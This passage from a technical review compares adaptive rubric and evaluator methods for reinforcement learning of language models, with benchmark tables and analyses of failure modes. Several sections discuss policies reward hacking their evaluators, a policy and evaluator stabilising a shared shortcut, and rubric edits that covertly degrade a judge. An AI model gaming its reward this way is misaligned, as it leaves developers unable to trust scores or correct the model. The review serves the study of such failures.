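| Fixed rubrics | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| Fixed rubrics plus criteria from a separate frozen 8B model | 39.5 | 51.7 |
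| Fixed rubrics plus criteria from GPT-4.1 | 42.3 | 52.9 |
| EvoRubric without training on the rubric-writing task | 41.6 | 49.9 |
| EvoRubric | 45.1 | 53.8 |

Training on the rubric-writing task raised the scores by 3.6 and 3.8 points. This is fairly direct evidence that a rubric writer benefits from training, not just from seeing new responses. But on LLMEval-Med, the full method beat the fixed rubrics by only 0.8 points. Across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, the full method averaged 56.3, versus 52.9 for fixed rubrics. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 61.1 and 59.1.

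Three annotators also compared medical responses to 50 prompts without knowing which policy had written them. They preferred EvoRubric 42% of the time and the policy trained with a frozen 8B rubric writer 28% of the time. EvoRubric's responses were more concise and relevant but somewhat less complete. Mahmoud and colleagues found the opposite with fixed rubrics, which made answers more complete but less concise.

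Guan and colleagues also scored the policies on the base rubric alone, which did not change. The policy trained with evolving criteria scored higher than the one trained only on that rubric, so the added criteria had not made it worse by the original standards. However, the judge used in training also produced these scores, so they could reflect its mistakes.

### Switching when rewards saturate

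When one model is both the policy and the rubric writer, a developer must decide when to train each role. EvoLM, an earlier method, trains the policy for 50 steps, then the rubric writer for 50, and repeats. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen and colleagues reproduced this schedule and found that training the writer did not prevent ties, in which all eight responses in a group receive the same score. Ties occurred in 27% to 32% of groups up to step 800 and in 44% at step 1,000. The policy's average benchmark score rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training.

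Their own method, RACE (October 2026), switches in response to the rewards:

- **From policy to rubric writer:** RACE counts the groups whose scores are high and nearly equal. It switches when a running average of their share reaches a threshold, initially 40%.
- **From rubric writer to policy:** RACE compares the writer's average reward over the last five steps with the five before. It switches back when the improvement falls to a threshold, initially 0.005.

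While the policy trains, RACE sets aside groups whose responses are varied but whose scores barely differ. It stores the highest- and lowest-scoring response from each and later uses these pairs to train the rubric writer. The writer's reward for a new rubric is

new score gap / old score gap, limited to between −1 and 1

where the method replaces any old gap below 0.05 with 0.05. If the old rubric scored the two responses 0.10 apart, a new rubric that scores them 0.08 apart in the same direction earns 0.8. One that reverses the order earns a negative reward.

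The old rubric therefore determines which response counts as better, even though RACE chose the group because that rubric barely separated its responses. If the small gap was noise, the writer learns to reproduce it. The reward also stops rising once the new gap matches the old one, so it doesn't train the writer to widen the gap unless the old gap was below 0.05.

After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 and EvoLM 71.3 across eight benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and code. RACE updated its rubric writer 200 times, compared with 500 for EvoLM. When Chen and colleagues returned to phases of 50 steps but kept the rest of RACE, the average fell to 71.3.

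The comparison does not fully separate the effect of adaptive switching from that of better phase lengths. RACE adjusts its thresholds to aim for about 25 policy steps followed by 12 rubric steps. With targets of 10 and 5, it averaged 71.4, close to the result with fixed phases. Comparing RACE with a fixed schedule of 25 and 12 steps would have been more informative.

### A critic that looks for one flaw

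A rubric writer rewarded for spread can earn its reward by picking out differences unrelated to quality. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having an outside checker test the writer's claims. The writer here is a "critic", a language model that reads a response and names one likely flaw, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would make a program fail. The checker then looks up the fact or runs the test. This game is adversarial because the critic and the policy compete for a single point, which goes to the critic if the flaw is real and to the policy if it isn't.

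The method rests on a simple identity. Let R be 1 when a response meets a criterion and 0 when it doesn't. A response is fully correct only if it meets every criterion, so

R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ = the smallest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ

If a biography contains 19 true claims and one false one, both sides equal 0. A critic that always found the false claim would give the correct reward with one check instead of 20. Real critics miss flaws, so an incorrect response sometimes earns full reward.

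In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to write eight-sentence biographies, and a checker used Wikipedia to verify claims. RLAC raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9% with 77,000 checks during training. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% with 439,000. For programming, Wu and colleagues trained a policy on 2,000 problems, and it averaged 56.6% on a set of coding benchmarks. A policy trained on about 22,000 problems with ordinary test cases averaged 55.9%.

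They also tested whether the critic needs training. The table shows the average number of claims per biography for a 4-billion-parameter policy:

| Critic | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

A higher share of the policy's claims were correct with the frozen critic, partly because the policy made fewer claims. With the trained critic, it made nearly four more correct claims and one more incorrect one. Which critic is better depends on how much harm a false claim does.

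On programming problems, as the policy learned to avoid the bugs the frozen critic looked for, the share of that critic's proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy scored only slightly higher with the trained critic, solving 93.3% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval compared with 92.1% with the frozen critic, a difference of two problems.

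RLAC relies on a checker to keep its critic from reporting flaws that are not real. Checking whether a flaw is real is straightforward for dates and code, but not for a counselling reply or a short story. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories but have not tested it on them.

### Does joint training create an automatic curriculum?

Ding and colleagues argue that joint training automatically produces a curriculum, a sequence of tasks from easier to harder, because the rubric writer must find more demanding criteria as the policy masters the old ones.

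DynamicRubric gives the rubric writer its largest reward, 0.25, for a criterion that half of the responses meet. If the policy improves and 90% of responses meet it, the criterion earns only 0.09, so the writer does better by finding another that about half of them meet. But the new criterion need not be harder, because the reward keeps the pass rate near 50% even if the criterion just concerns something different, such as whether an answer begins with a greeting.

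Better benchmark scores are therefore not enough to establish the claim. Three further results would support it:

- **Later criteria are harder.** Researchers could save rubrics from several points in training and apply them all to the same early policy's responses. The early policy should do worse on the later rubrics.
- **The added difficulty concerns quality.** Human experts, or some other outside standard, should agree with the order in which the later rubrics rank responses.
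- **The sequence matters.** An early policy should learn more from the early rubric writer than from the later one, and a later policy should learn more from the later writer.

The fresh-against-stale test in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* tests only half of the last point. The later rubric writer was better for the later policy, but nobody tried it on the initial policy. If it were better for both, it would be a better rubric writer in general, and a developer could use it from the start. The AMARIS experiments suggest that this is possible, since keeping the final criteria from an adaptive run fixed throughout a new run gave most of the benefit of changing them during training.

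RACE provides mixed evidence. Its criteria became more concrete, with the share naming a specific expected value rising from 10.1% to 18.0%. But the average standard deviation within a group fell from 0.073 to 0.064 during training, and the share of groups with exact ties hardly changed (24.2% to 22.4%). In 95.5% of the tied groups, every response scored at least 0.8. The rubric writer prevented a sharp rise in saturation but did not keep the criteria demanding enough to preserve the original spread.

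Chen and colleagues also report that the policy phases shortened from an average of 27.0 steps in the first half of training to 21.4 in the second. They suggest that the policy saturated its rewards sooner as it improved. The control system could also have shortened the phases, because it lowers the switching threshold when they last longer than 25 steps.

EvoRubric seems to have produced fewer new criteria as training continued. Guan and colleagues had experts examine the stored criteria for 20 medical questions. The number of valid and distinct criteria in the 8-billion-parameter model's memory that went beyond the base rubrics fell from 165 after the first pass through the training data to 118 after the fourth. The audit didn't measure difficulty, so the remaining criteria could still be harder than the earlier ones.

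The strongest evidence that a trained evaluator keeps finding a policy's flaws comes from RLAC, because its checker confirms that the flaws are real. The trained critic kept finding bugs at nearly the same rate, while the frozen critic became less effective. This supports adapting the critic to the policy's current mistakes, but those mistakes could be new without being harder to fix.

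## Do adaptive rewards beat fixed ones in matched comparisons?

An evaluator that keeps finding flaws is useful only if it leads to a better policy. RLAC's trained critic kept finding bugs, but the policy trained with it was hardly better at programming than one trained with a frozen critic. To test whether adapting an evaluator helps, researchers have to compare the outputs of policies whose training differs only in whether the evaluator adapts.

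### What a fair test needs

In a matched comparison, the policies trained with fixed and adaptive rewards should start from the same model and use the same training prompts, judge and amount of compute. Adaptive methods make extra calls to a language model, so an equal number of training steps doesn't guarantee equal compute.

To compare fixed and adaptive rewards, the measure of quality must stay the same and should play no part in training. The training reward can't be that measure, because an adaptive evaluator changes what a score means. In experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, attempts passed about 95% of the criteria on average with a fixed rubric and 67% to 74% with changing rubrics, but the best policy came from a run with changing rubrics.

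As in the AMARIS experiments, a fair test also needs a control run that uses the adaptive method's final evaluator from start to finish. This separates the benefit of better criteria from the benefit of changing them during training. Each version also needs several runs, because two runs with the same settings can produce different results.

### Replacing only the criteria that every response satisfies

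*RARE* compared fixed and adaptive rubrics by training a 4-billion-parameter model to write complete video scripts from short creative requests. Its main method works as follows:

1. Before training, GPT-5.4 compares eight of the untrained model's scripts for each request and writes a rubric of three to eight criteria.
2. During training, the policy writes eight scripts per request, and Qwen3.7-Plus scores them on each criterion.
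3. If all eight scripts get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 may replace it with one that covers a remaining difference in quality. It replaces at most three at a time and leaves the other criteria alone.
4. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria, and GRPO uses the combined scores. The revised rubric stays in place for the next time the request comes up.

The replacements came in three versions. Positive criteria gave full marks for a desirable quality. Negative criteria gave full marks for avoiding a flaw the editor had seen in the scripts, and fewer marks the worse the flaw was. The third version allowed both kinds of criteria.

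GPT-5.4 then graded scripts for 596 held-out requests on twelve fixed metrics. These covered how well each script fulfilled the request, held together as a story, could be filmed and worked as drama. The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over three types of video and, for trained policies, over four runs with different random seeds.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 63.66 |
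| **A rubric for each request** | |
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| RARE, positive replacements | 73.96 |
| RARE, both kinds | 74.63 |
| RARE, negative replacements | 75.80 |
| RLER, adapted to this task | 70.37 |
| **One rubric for each type of video** | |
| Fixed | 72.81 |
| RARE, revised five times | 73.89 |
| Meta Policy Optimization, adapted to this task | 71.61 |

The best adaptive version beat its fixed counterpart by 3.82 points, or about 0.9 of the 24 marks available for a script. The lead was similar for all three types of video, from 3.55 to 4.02 points. The fixed rubrics produced about two-thirds of the adaptive version's improvement over the untrained model.

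Adapting the rubric did not always help. The adapted versions of RLER and Meta Policy Optimization both scored below the fixed rubrics they were meant to improve on.

Negative criteria may have worked best because they separated the scripts more often, restoring some variation in 78.2% of replacements, compared with 67.5% for positive criteria. They also lasted longer. Among criteria that reappeared unchanged in the second pass through the data, all eight scripts got full marks on 24.5% of the negative ones and 34.1% of the positive ones. Gunjal and colleagues had found that "pitfall" criteria written before training made no difference, so it may matter that the negative criteria here target flaws the policy actually shows.

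GPT-5.4 wrote the original rubrics and the replacements, and it also graded the test. The adaptive policy could therefore have learned to match GPT-5.4's preferences more than to write good scripts. To check this, *RARE* had Claude Sonnet 5 compare the scripts without knowing which method had produced them, and Claude also preferred the adaptive policy's. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs in the same way. The majority preferred the adaptive policy's script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric policy's in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine. If each unresolved pair counts as half a win, the adaptive policy's share is 70.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60.0% to 80.8%. The students were not screenwriters and saw scripts from only one of the four seeds, but their choices make it unlikely that the gain reflects only GPT-5.4's preferences.

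The gains on other kinds of text were smaller. On WritingBench, which other researchers designed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded, the untrained model scored 8.22 out of 10, the fixed-rubric policy 8.26 and the adaptive policy 8.34. On BiGGen Bench, a general test scored from 1 to 5, the same three models scored 4.04, 4.15 and 4.26. Each of these comparisons used a single training run.

The extra compute was modest. Replacing criteria for individual requests raised the number of calls to the judge and editor by 7.8%.

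*RARE* isolated the effect of one revision. At the first change to each shared rubric, it split training into two branches with the same model, optimiser state and order of data. One branch kept the old rubric for 20 more steps, and the other used the new one. The new rubric's lead grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20. This shows that the revision improved the rubric, but a policy might have gained as much or more by using the revised version from the first step. *RARE* didn't train a policy on the final rubrics from the start.

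### Changing how an evaluator turns judgements into scores

EvoRS, the method of Li and colleagues, can change the criteria, how each is scored, and how the scores are combined. Suppose a response averages 0.8 on six criteria but contains made-up statistics. Adding a seventh criterion, on which it scores 0, lowers the average only to 0.69. Multiplying the original average by a penalty of 0.4 instead lowers it to 0.32.

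Li and colleagues applied three scoring rules to 20 responses with problems such as made-up expertise. The average score was 0.96 with a checklist, 0.71 with a continuous quality score, and 0.42 with a scorer that deducted points for flaws.

EvoRS starts with one set of criteria for the whole task. Every five training steps, an agent running on GPT-5.4 looks for problems in recent responses and their scores, and proposes several changes to the evaluator. The system then scores the same stored responses with the current evaluator and each proposed version. These responses usually come from 12 prompts, chosen to include low scores, high scores, widely spread scores and a random sample. The evaluator changes only if a proposal corrects the problem it targets without damaging other useful distinctions.

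In a writing run, for example, the agent found at step 25 that scores were too close together and that some responses read like templates. It tightened three of the six criteria to penalise placeholders and unsupported details, among other faults. On 48 stored responses, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.067 to 0.073. Such a test can confirm that an edit does what the agent intended, but it can't show whether the intention was right, because the stored responses have no human ratings.

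Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps on each of two tasks. All the methods that score responses against a rubric used the same judge. Three models not used in training graded the results on WritingBench and on CoSER, a test of role-play in long conversations. Both benchmarks are scored out of 100.

| Training reward | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.89 | 60.91 |
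| Fixed criteria for the whole task | 56.28 | 59.91 |
| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.55 | 60.00 |
| RLER, adapted to these tasks | 56.17 | 59.62 |
| Open Rubric System, adapted to these tasks | 56.43 | 58.60 |
| EvoRS, changing only criteria | 56.59 | 61.16 |
| EvoRS | 57.00 | 65.68 |

On role-play, EvoRS beat the policy trained with fixed per-prompt criteria in 145 of 194 conversations. Its advantage on writing was slight, with 502 wins, 463 losses and 29 ties. EvoRS had the highest average on both tests under all three graders.

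EvoRS has a large lead on role-play partly because the other four rewards, both fixed and earlier adaptive ones, left the policy slightly worse than the untrained model. One reason is repetition, which can be counted without relying on a judge's taste. The share of repeated sentences was 7.0% for the untrained model, 15.8% with fixed criteria for each prompt, 23.1% with RLER and 1.1% with EvoRS.

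On role-play, changing only the criteria produced about a fifth of the full method's gain over its initial fixed criteria. Most of the gain therefore depended on changing the scoring rules and how they were combined, which most adaptive rubric methods keep fixed.

EvoRS had a smaller advantage with a larger policy. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with EvoRS scored 66.37 on role-play, compared with 62.04 for one trained with fixed criteria and 64.55 for the untrained model. The lead over fixed criteria was 4.3 points, down from 5.7 with the smaller policy, and the lead over the untrained model was 1.8 points, down from 4.8.

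The methods trained for the same number of steps but used different amounts of compute. On writing, a step took an average of 802 seconds with EvoRS, compared with 664 with fixed criteria for each prompt and 511 with fixed criteria for the whole task. A fixed-criteria run could have completed more steps in the same time, although this might not have helped on role-play, where the fixed reward was already making the results worse.

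### Could training have used the final evaluator from the start?

Li and colleagues also ran a control that most comparisons lack, using the final EvoRS evaluator, unchanged, to train a new policy from the first step. This policy scored 56.31 on writing and 60.57 on role-play. Its gain over the fixed criteria that EvoRS started with was only 4% of the full method's gain on writing and 12% on role-play.

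In the AMARIS experiments, by contrast, using the final criteria from the start produced about 86% of the gain. Differences between the methods may explain this. AMARIS edits one set of criteria for each broad area, such as medicine or creative writing, and better criteria for a whole area should suit a policy at any stage. EvoRS can also add penalties for habits that appear during a run. A new policy may not have those habits, and may later develop others that the frozen evaluator doesn't cover.

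Chance may also have affected the results. On role-play, removing one part of the editing process, such as the memory of earlier edits, lowered the score by 1.8 to 3.3 points. If results depend this much on which edits a run happens to make, researchers would need several adaptive runs, each with its own control, to measure the value of continued change precisely. The role-play gap of 5.1 points is larger than any of these effects, but the writing gap of 0.7 points is small enough to be uncertain.

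### Agents scored by unit tests

The experiments by Gandhi and colleagues avoid the problem of judging quality with a language model. Their main benchmark, AppWorld, uses unit tests to check whether an agent has completed a task in simulated apps. The policies trained on rubrics never received the results of these tests.

For the changing rubrics, GPT-5.4 proposes criteria from the task description, then adds more after reading each of the policy's six attempts. The method merges the proposals, has GPT-5.4 score every attempt, and drops any criterion that all six pass. The reward is the number of passes minus the number of failures, divided by their total.

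A second feature, step credit, divides each attempt's advantage among its steps. The judge identifies the steps that decided each verdict. When an attempt's advantage is positive, a step linked only to passed criteria gets three times as much credit as a step linked to one passed criterion and two failed ones. When the advantage is negative, the steps linked to failed criteria receive most of the penalty.

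The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the last three checkpoints of each run. The customer-service test was not part of training.

| Training reward | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, unfamiliar apps | Bank customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Unit tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
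| Changing rubrics | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| Changing rubrics with step credit | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

Without step credit, changing the rubrics made little difference: scores were 1.0 and 0.3 points higher than with the fixed rubric on two tests and 1.2 points lower on the third. With step credit, scores were 3.4, 2.1 and 1.7 points higher with changing rubrics. This is probably because step credit needs both passes and failures within an attempt. By the last quarter of training, 92% of attempts lacked that mix with the fixed rubric, compared with 57% with changing rubrics.

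Results are more mixed on AppWorld's stricter measure, which counts how often an agent completes every task in a group of related tasks, called a scenario. On the normal tasks, the agent trained with the full method completed 70.6% of scenarios, compared with 59.9% for the agent trained with the plain fixed rubric. On tasks with unfamiliar apps, the agent trained with the plain fixed rubric did slightly better, completing 42.4% compared with 40.7%.

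Each policy comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be noise. The rubrics also differed in how specific they were. The fixed rubric had to cover all 90 training tasks, so its criteria were general, such as whether the agent protected passwords. In contrast, 84% of the full method's criteria applied to only one task. For a request to follow artists from the user's playlists, one criterion was whether the agent had used only the user's own playlists. A fixed rubric written separately for each task could have included that check too. Without a comparison against such rubrics, we can't tell how much of the gain came from adapting to the policy and how much from having more specific criteria.

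### Searching for better agents with changing evaluators

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and changing evaluators without reinforcement learning. Its system leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches for better agent programs, the code and instructions that direct the model. A model edits an existing program, the system tests the result, and promising versions become starting points for further edits. Improvements accumulate, as in training, but the system keeps old versions and can return to them.

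The search runs in stages, each using one frozen evaluator while the system looks for better ones. At the end of a stage, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, such as human grades for proofs. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, so it never compares programs by two different standards.

The baseline runs the same kind of search with fixed evaluators:

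| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Changing evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE) | Held-out tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Programming (Polyglot) | Held-out tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing papers, equal search cost | Accepted by AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Writing proofs, equal search cost | Average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Writing proofs, best program found | Average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

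In programming, the baseline used the benchmark's tests, while the new system used those tests and a changing AI code reviewer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of adding a reviewer from the effect of letting it change. The two DeepSWE searches also looked about equally good at equal cost, and the new system did better only when both continued.

For papers and proofs, the graders included evaluators that the new system had produced. With the new system's grader excluded, its best proof-writing program averaged 4.03, ahead of the baseline's 3.60 but no better than the 4.08 of an existing program designed by people. The new system's papers did better than the baseline's with every reviewer on the panel, including three that the system had not produced. But the strictest of those three accepted only 2% of the new system's papers, compared with 1% of the baseline's. These main comparisons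 also rest on one search for each method.

In another test, Iacob and colleagues changed the task instead of the evaluator. The programs designed rewards for teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the system placed increasingly large obstacles in the robot's path. On a held-out jumping task, the resulting rewards scored 0.365 on average, compared with 0.306 when the walking task stayed the same. All five searches with the changing task produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five with the fixed task. Harder tasks can therefore provide some of the benefit researchers seek from changing evaluators.

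### Methods tested by their rivals

Adaptive methods have tended to do better in their own papers than in other researchers' tests. Shao and colleagues found that the criteria RLER added during training raised scores by up to 2 points. *RARE* tested an adapted version of RLER, which scored 1.6 points below fixed rubrics. Li and colleagues built another adapted version, which scored below fixed task-wide criteria by 0.1 points on writing and 0.3 on role-play. Meta Policy Optimization beat every fixed prompt on essays in its own paper, but scored 1.2 points below a fixed rubric on video scripts.

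The change of task may explain some of this. Shao and colleagues designed RLER for agents that search the web, where new criteria can reward facts the policy has just discovered. Scripts and role-play offer fewer such facts. The adapted Meta Policy Optimization also revised its rubric only five times, compared with 40 in the original essay experiment, to match RARE's schedule.

The methods didn't always have equally capable editors either. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote RLER's new criteria, while GPT-5.4 designed the changes for EvoRS. They also chose the agent for EvoRS by trying several on sample writing and role-play problems. A stronger editor probably doesn't explain all of EvoRS's lead, because a version of EvoRS that kept the same editing process but changed only criteria scored just 1.5 points above RLER on role-play.

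These tests are therefore weak evidence about which adaptive method is best. The comparisons with fixed rubrics are more reliable because a fixed rubric has fewer settings that rival researchers can get wrong, but the rubric's quality still affects the comparison. On role-play, for example, EvoRS was compared with fixed criteria that produced worse results than no training.

The policies in the training experiments were also small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In *RARE*, the much larger Qwen3.8-Max scored 91.07 on the script test without training for the task, compared with 75.80 for the best adaptive policy. A stronger model would probably saturate the initial rubrics sooner, which might make replacing criteria more useful, but its remaining flaws might be harder for an editor to find.

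## How can an adaptive evaluator go wrong, and what holds it in place?

Some adaptive methods produced worse policies than fixed rubrics in those comparisons. A changing evaluator can respond to the policy's new flaws, but it can also start to reward the wrong things. Many methods therefore include an anchor, a part that stays fixed or depends on outside data, such as expert rubrics or ranked responses.

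### High spread in the wrong direction

As explained earlier, a criterion earns the same reward for spread if every verdict on it is reversed. Suppose four responses answer a question about taking a strong painkiller with alcohol. Three warn of the danger, and the fourth tells the user not to worry. The table compares two possible criteria, with GRPO advantages in brackets.

| Criterion | The three that warn | The one that doesn't | Spread reward |
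|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of the danger | Met (+0.58) | Not met (−1.73) | 0.1875 |
| Reassures the user | Not met (−0.58) | Met (+1.73) | 0.1875 |

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* points out that both criteria earn the same spread reward in DynamicRubric but push the policy in opposite directions.

A complete reversal is unlikely in practice, because the writer starts as a language model that can already recognize good answers to some extent, and DynamicRubric instructs it to write criteria that good responses meet. The writer is more likely to pick differences that have little to do with quality, such as whether a response uses headings.

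The role-play experiments by Li and colleagues show that high score spread and poor quality can occur together. RLER, which keeps the added criteria with the most spread, had an average within-group score variance of 0.0137, compared with 0.0063 for EvoRS. But RLER showed more known reward-hacking patterns (9.6%) than EvoRS (5.3%) or the untrained model (6.1%), and its policy was worse than both. The variances are only roughly comparable because the two methods compute scores differently.

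### When the policy and evaluator share a shortcut

Wang and colleagues argue that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often stabilise a blind spot instead of removing it. They present this as a hypothesis, but EvoRubric's reward for agreement shows how it could happen. The model writes four sets of criteria for each question, and each set earns more if its scores correlate with the average of the other sets' scores. Suppose three sets reward padding and one rewards correct answers:

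| Response | Sets 1, 2 and 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Padded and wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Padded and correct | 1 | 1 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Short and correct | 0 | 1 |
| **Correlation with the other sets** | **0.89** | **0** |

The method uses only sets with a correlation above 0.2. Set 4 therefore has no effect on the policy's reward and can't add criteria to the memory, although it is the only set that measures correctness.

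Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness, but rewarding it helped in their experiments. Removing this reward lowered the HealthBench score by 4.3 points and the LLMEval-Med score by 3.6, so the sets probably agreed about real quality more often than about shortcuts.

URPO shows the risk more directly, because the same weights write and judge the responses. Without ranked responses from outside, the model remained a poor judge. On RewardBench's harder chat comparisons it was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. On safety comparisons its accuracy fell from 65.8% before training to 61.4% afterward. All the versions trained with ranked responses scored above 71% on the harder chat comparisons and above 85% on safety. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model without fine-tuning can't become a reliable judge from its own rewards alone. However,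 their test did not measure how well the model answered.

Ding and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a "fully self-supervised" version of EvoRubrics, without the physicians' rubrics, and report meaningful gains. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before RL | Self-supervised | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 23.8 | 34.0 | 36.6 |
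| RaR-Medicine | 45.7 | 41.7 | 60.5 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 7.50 | 6.55 | 7.74 |
| FollowBench | 38.8 | 34.5 | 53.9 |

The self-supervised version improved on HealthBench, which supplied its training questions, but got worse on the other three tests, one of which is also medical. The physicians' fixed rubrics had produced the same pattern.

The change to the rubric writer's reward may explain some of the difference. In both versions, the policy revises its answers using a new rubric, and the writer earns a reward if the answers improve. The full method measures improvement with the physicians' rubric, while the self-supervised version uses the new rubric itself. Suppose two of four answers end with a summary, and the new rubric includes a criterion for one. The criterion separates the answers, and the policy can easily add a summary to the other two. In the self-supervised version, the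 writer therefore earns rewards for both the separation and the improvement, even if the summaries are useless to patients.

This version also had more outside help than you would expect from its name. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, applied every criterion, and the policy had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric writer can be useful without reference rubrics if a strong outside judge applies its criteria. This is compatible with the URPO result, since the experiment doesn't show that a policy and evaluator can improve each other without outside help.

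Ding and colleagues also suggest that the self-supervised writer drifted towards safety, which the medical training data emphasise. It judged 53.8% of RubricBench's safety comparisons correctly, compared with 28.8% for the original model. But it had already reached 57.5% after its initial fine-tuning, before the self-supervised training. That training hardly changed its overall accuracy, which went from 50.7% to 51.0%.

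### A score that changes its meaning

When the criteria change during training, a higher reward may mean only that the test has become easier. Suppose a developer saves responses from steps 100 and 200 and scores both sets with the criteria in use at each step:

| Responses from | Criteria at step 100 | Criteria at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Step 200 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The logged reward would rise from 0.70 to 0.84, even though the policy became worse by 0.04 under each set of criteria. The easier criteria added 0.18, which hid the decline. Harder criteria could also make an improving policy look worse.

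This problem doesn't affect GRPO's updates as long as the same criteria apply to the whole group. But a developer can't use the average reward to choose the best checkpoint or decide when to stop training.

One solution is to rescore saved responses, as in the table. EvoRS does this when it tests a proposed edit. Guan and colleagues instead track progress with base criteria that never change. But their policy also trains on these criteria, so it could learn to exploit them, and the scores would keep rising.

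Li and colleagues reduced this risk by checking for problems without the knowledge of the language model that designed their evaluator. They defined categories of reward hacking before comparing the methods, then checked all the responses without knowing which method had produced them. On writing tasks, the rate of reward hacking was 7.7% for the untrained model, 14.7% after training with fixed criteria for each prompt, and 6.5% after training with EvoRS. They also collected blind preference rankings for 480 groups of responses, and EvoRS agreed with these more closely than the other methods did at most checkpoints. Categories written in advance can miss new kinds of exploitation, but changes to the training criteria can't affect what they measure.

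Testing edits before using them also seems to help. When Li and colleagues removed EvoRS's option to reject every proposed edit, its role-play score fell from 65.7 to 63.9. But in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for edits that preserved a judge's accuracy on a benchmark and found some that reduced its accuracy on other data by up to 27.9%.

### Ranked responses as an anchor

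DynamicRubric uses ranked responses to discourage criteria that favor worse responses. A frozen judge applies the writer's criteria to seven other responses to the same prompt. The ranking of these responses is already known, but the writer has no access to them, so it can't tailor its criteria to them.

For each pair of ranked responses, the writer's reward includes

ln σ(score of the better response − score of the worse response)

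where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the better response scores 0.8 and the worse one 0.4, this is −0.51. Reversing the scores lowers it to −0.91, and a tie gives −0.69. The method gives most weight to the top of the ranking. The pair in first and second place has a weight of 1, while the pair in sixth and seventh place has a weight of only 1/32.

The researchers removed each reward in turn and tested the resulting rubric writers on six sets of existing preferences:

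| Rewards used to train the writer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.8% |
| Ranked responses only | 52.7% |
| Spread only | 56.9% |
| Both | 58.1% |

Training on spread alone improved accuracy considerably, so the writer did not learn to reverse its judgements. Removing the ranked responses lowered performance by only 1.2 points, compared with 5.4 for removing the spread reward.

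Spreading out scores raises accuracy on this test because ties count as errors. The untrained writer scored 36.4% on the pairs in JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%. A writer that ties two responses in 20% of pairs would gain about 10 points by choosing between them at random. Some of the spread reward's benefit may therefore come from breaking ties rather than from recognising quality better. The experiment also tested the writers only as judges. A policy trained for many steps could exploit a small error in direction that barely affects accuracy on existing responses.

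Ranked responses also provide little protection against new habits. Suppose half of the policy's responses now open with "Okay", but none of the seven ranked responses do. A criterion that rewards this opening gets the maximum spread reward. It gives all seven ranked responses the same score, so it doesn't change their order and only shrinks the gaps between their total scores. If it has a quarter of the total weight, a gap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.3, and the reward for that pair falls only from −0.51 to −0.55.

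New rankings could fix this if they included responses with the habit. Tencent refreshes the ranked examples for WeChat Search so the evaluator can follow changing goals. The anchor therefore also needs updates, and the value of those updates depends on who or what ranks the new responses.

### Reference rubrics, base criteria and validity checks

The full version of EvoRubrics rewards a new rubric for resembling the physicians' rubric and for leading to revisions that score higher on it. A useful criterion that the physicians never considered lowers the similarity rating, and the revisions it prompts earn nothing unless they also score higher on the physicians' rubric. Tying new rubrics this closely to the physicians' rubric can therefore preserve the omissions that new criteria are meant to correct.

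The self-supervised results show that the reference rubrics matter, but not how much each of their two uses contributes. In other experiments, Ding and colleagues removed one or more parts of the writer's reward, and the HealthBench score fell from 36.6 to between 29.1 and 34.5. When they removed only one part, scores on the medical tests fell most without the reward for varied criteria or the reward for useful revisions.

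EvoRubric has two anchors that don't depend on human judgements. The first is a permanent base rubric with two to eight criteria for each question. These criteria can contribute as much to the policy's reward as all the newer ones combined, so the policy loses reward if it meets only the newer ones. The second is a validity check, in which a frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that conflict with medical facts, duplicate a base criterion or set arbitrary length or style requirements.

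Guan and colleagues tested what happens without the validity check, using an 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| EvoRubric without the validity check | 43.1 | 47.8 |
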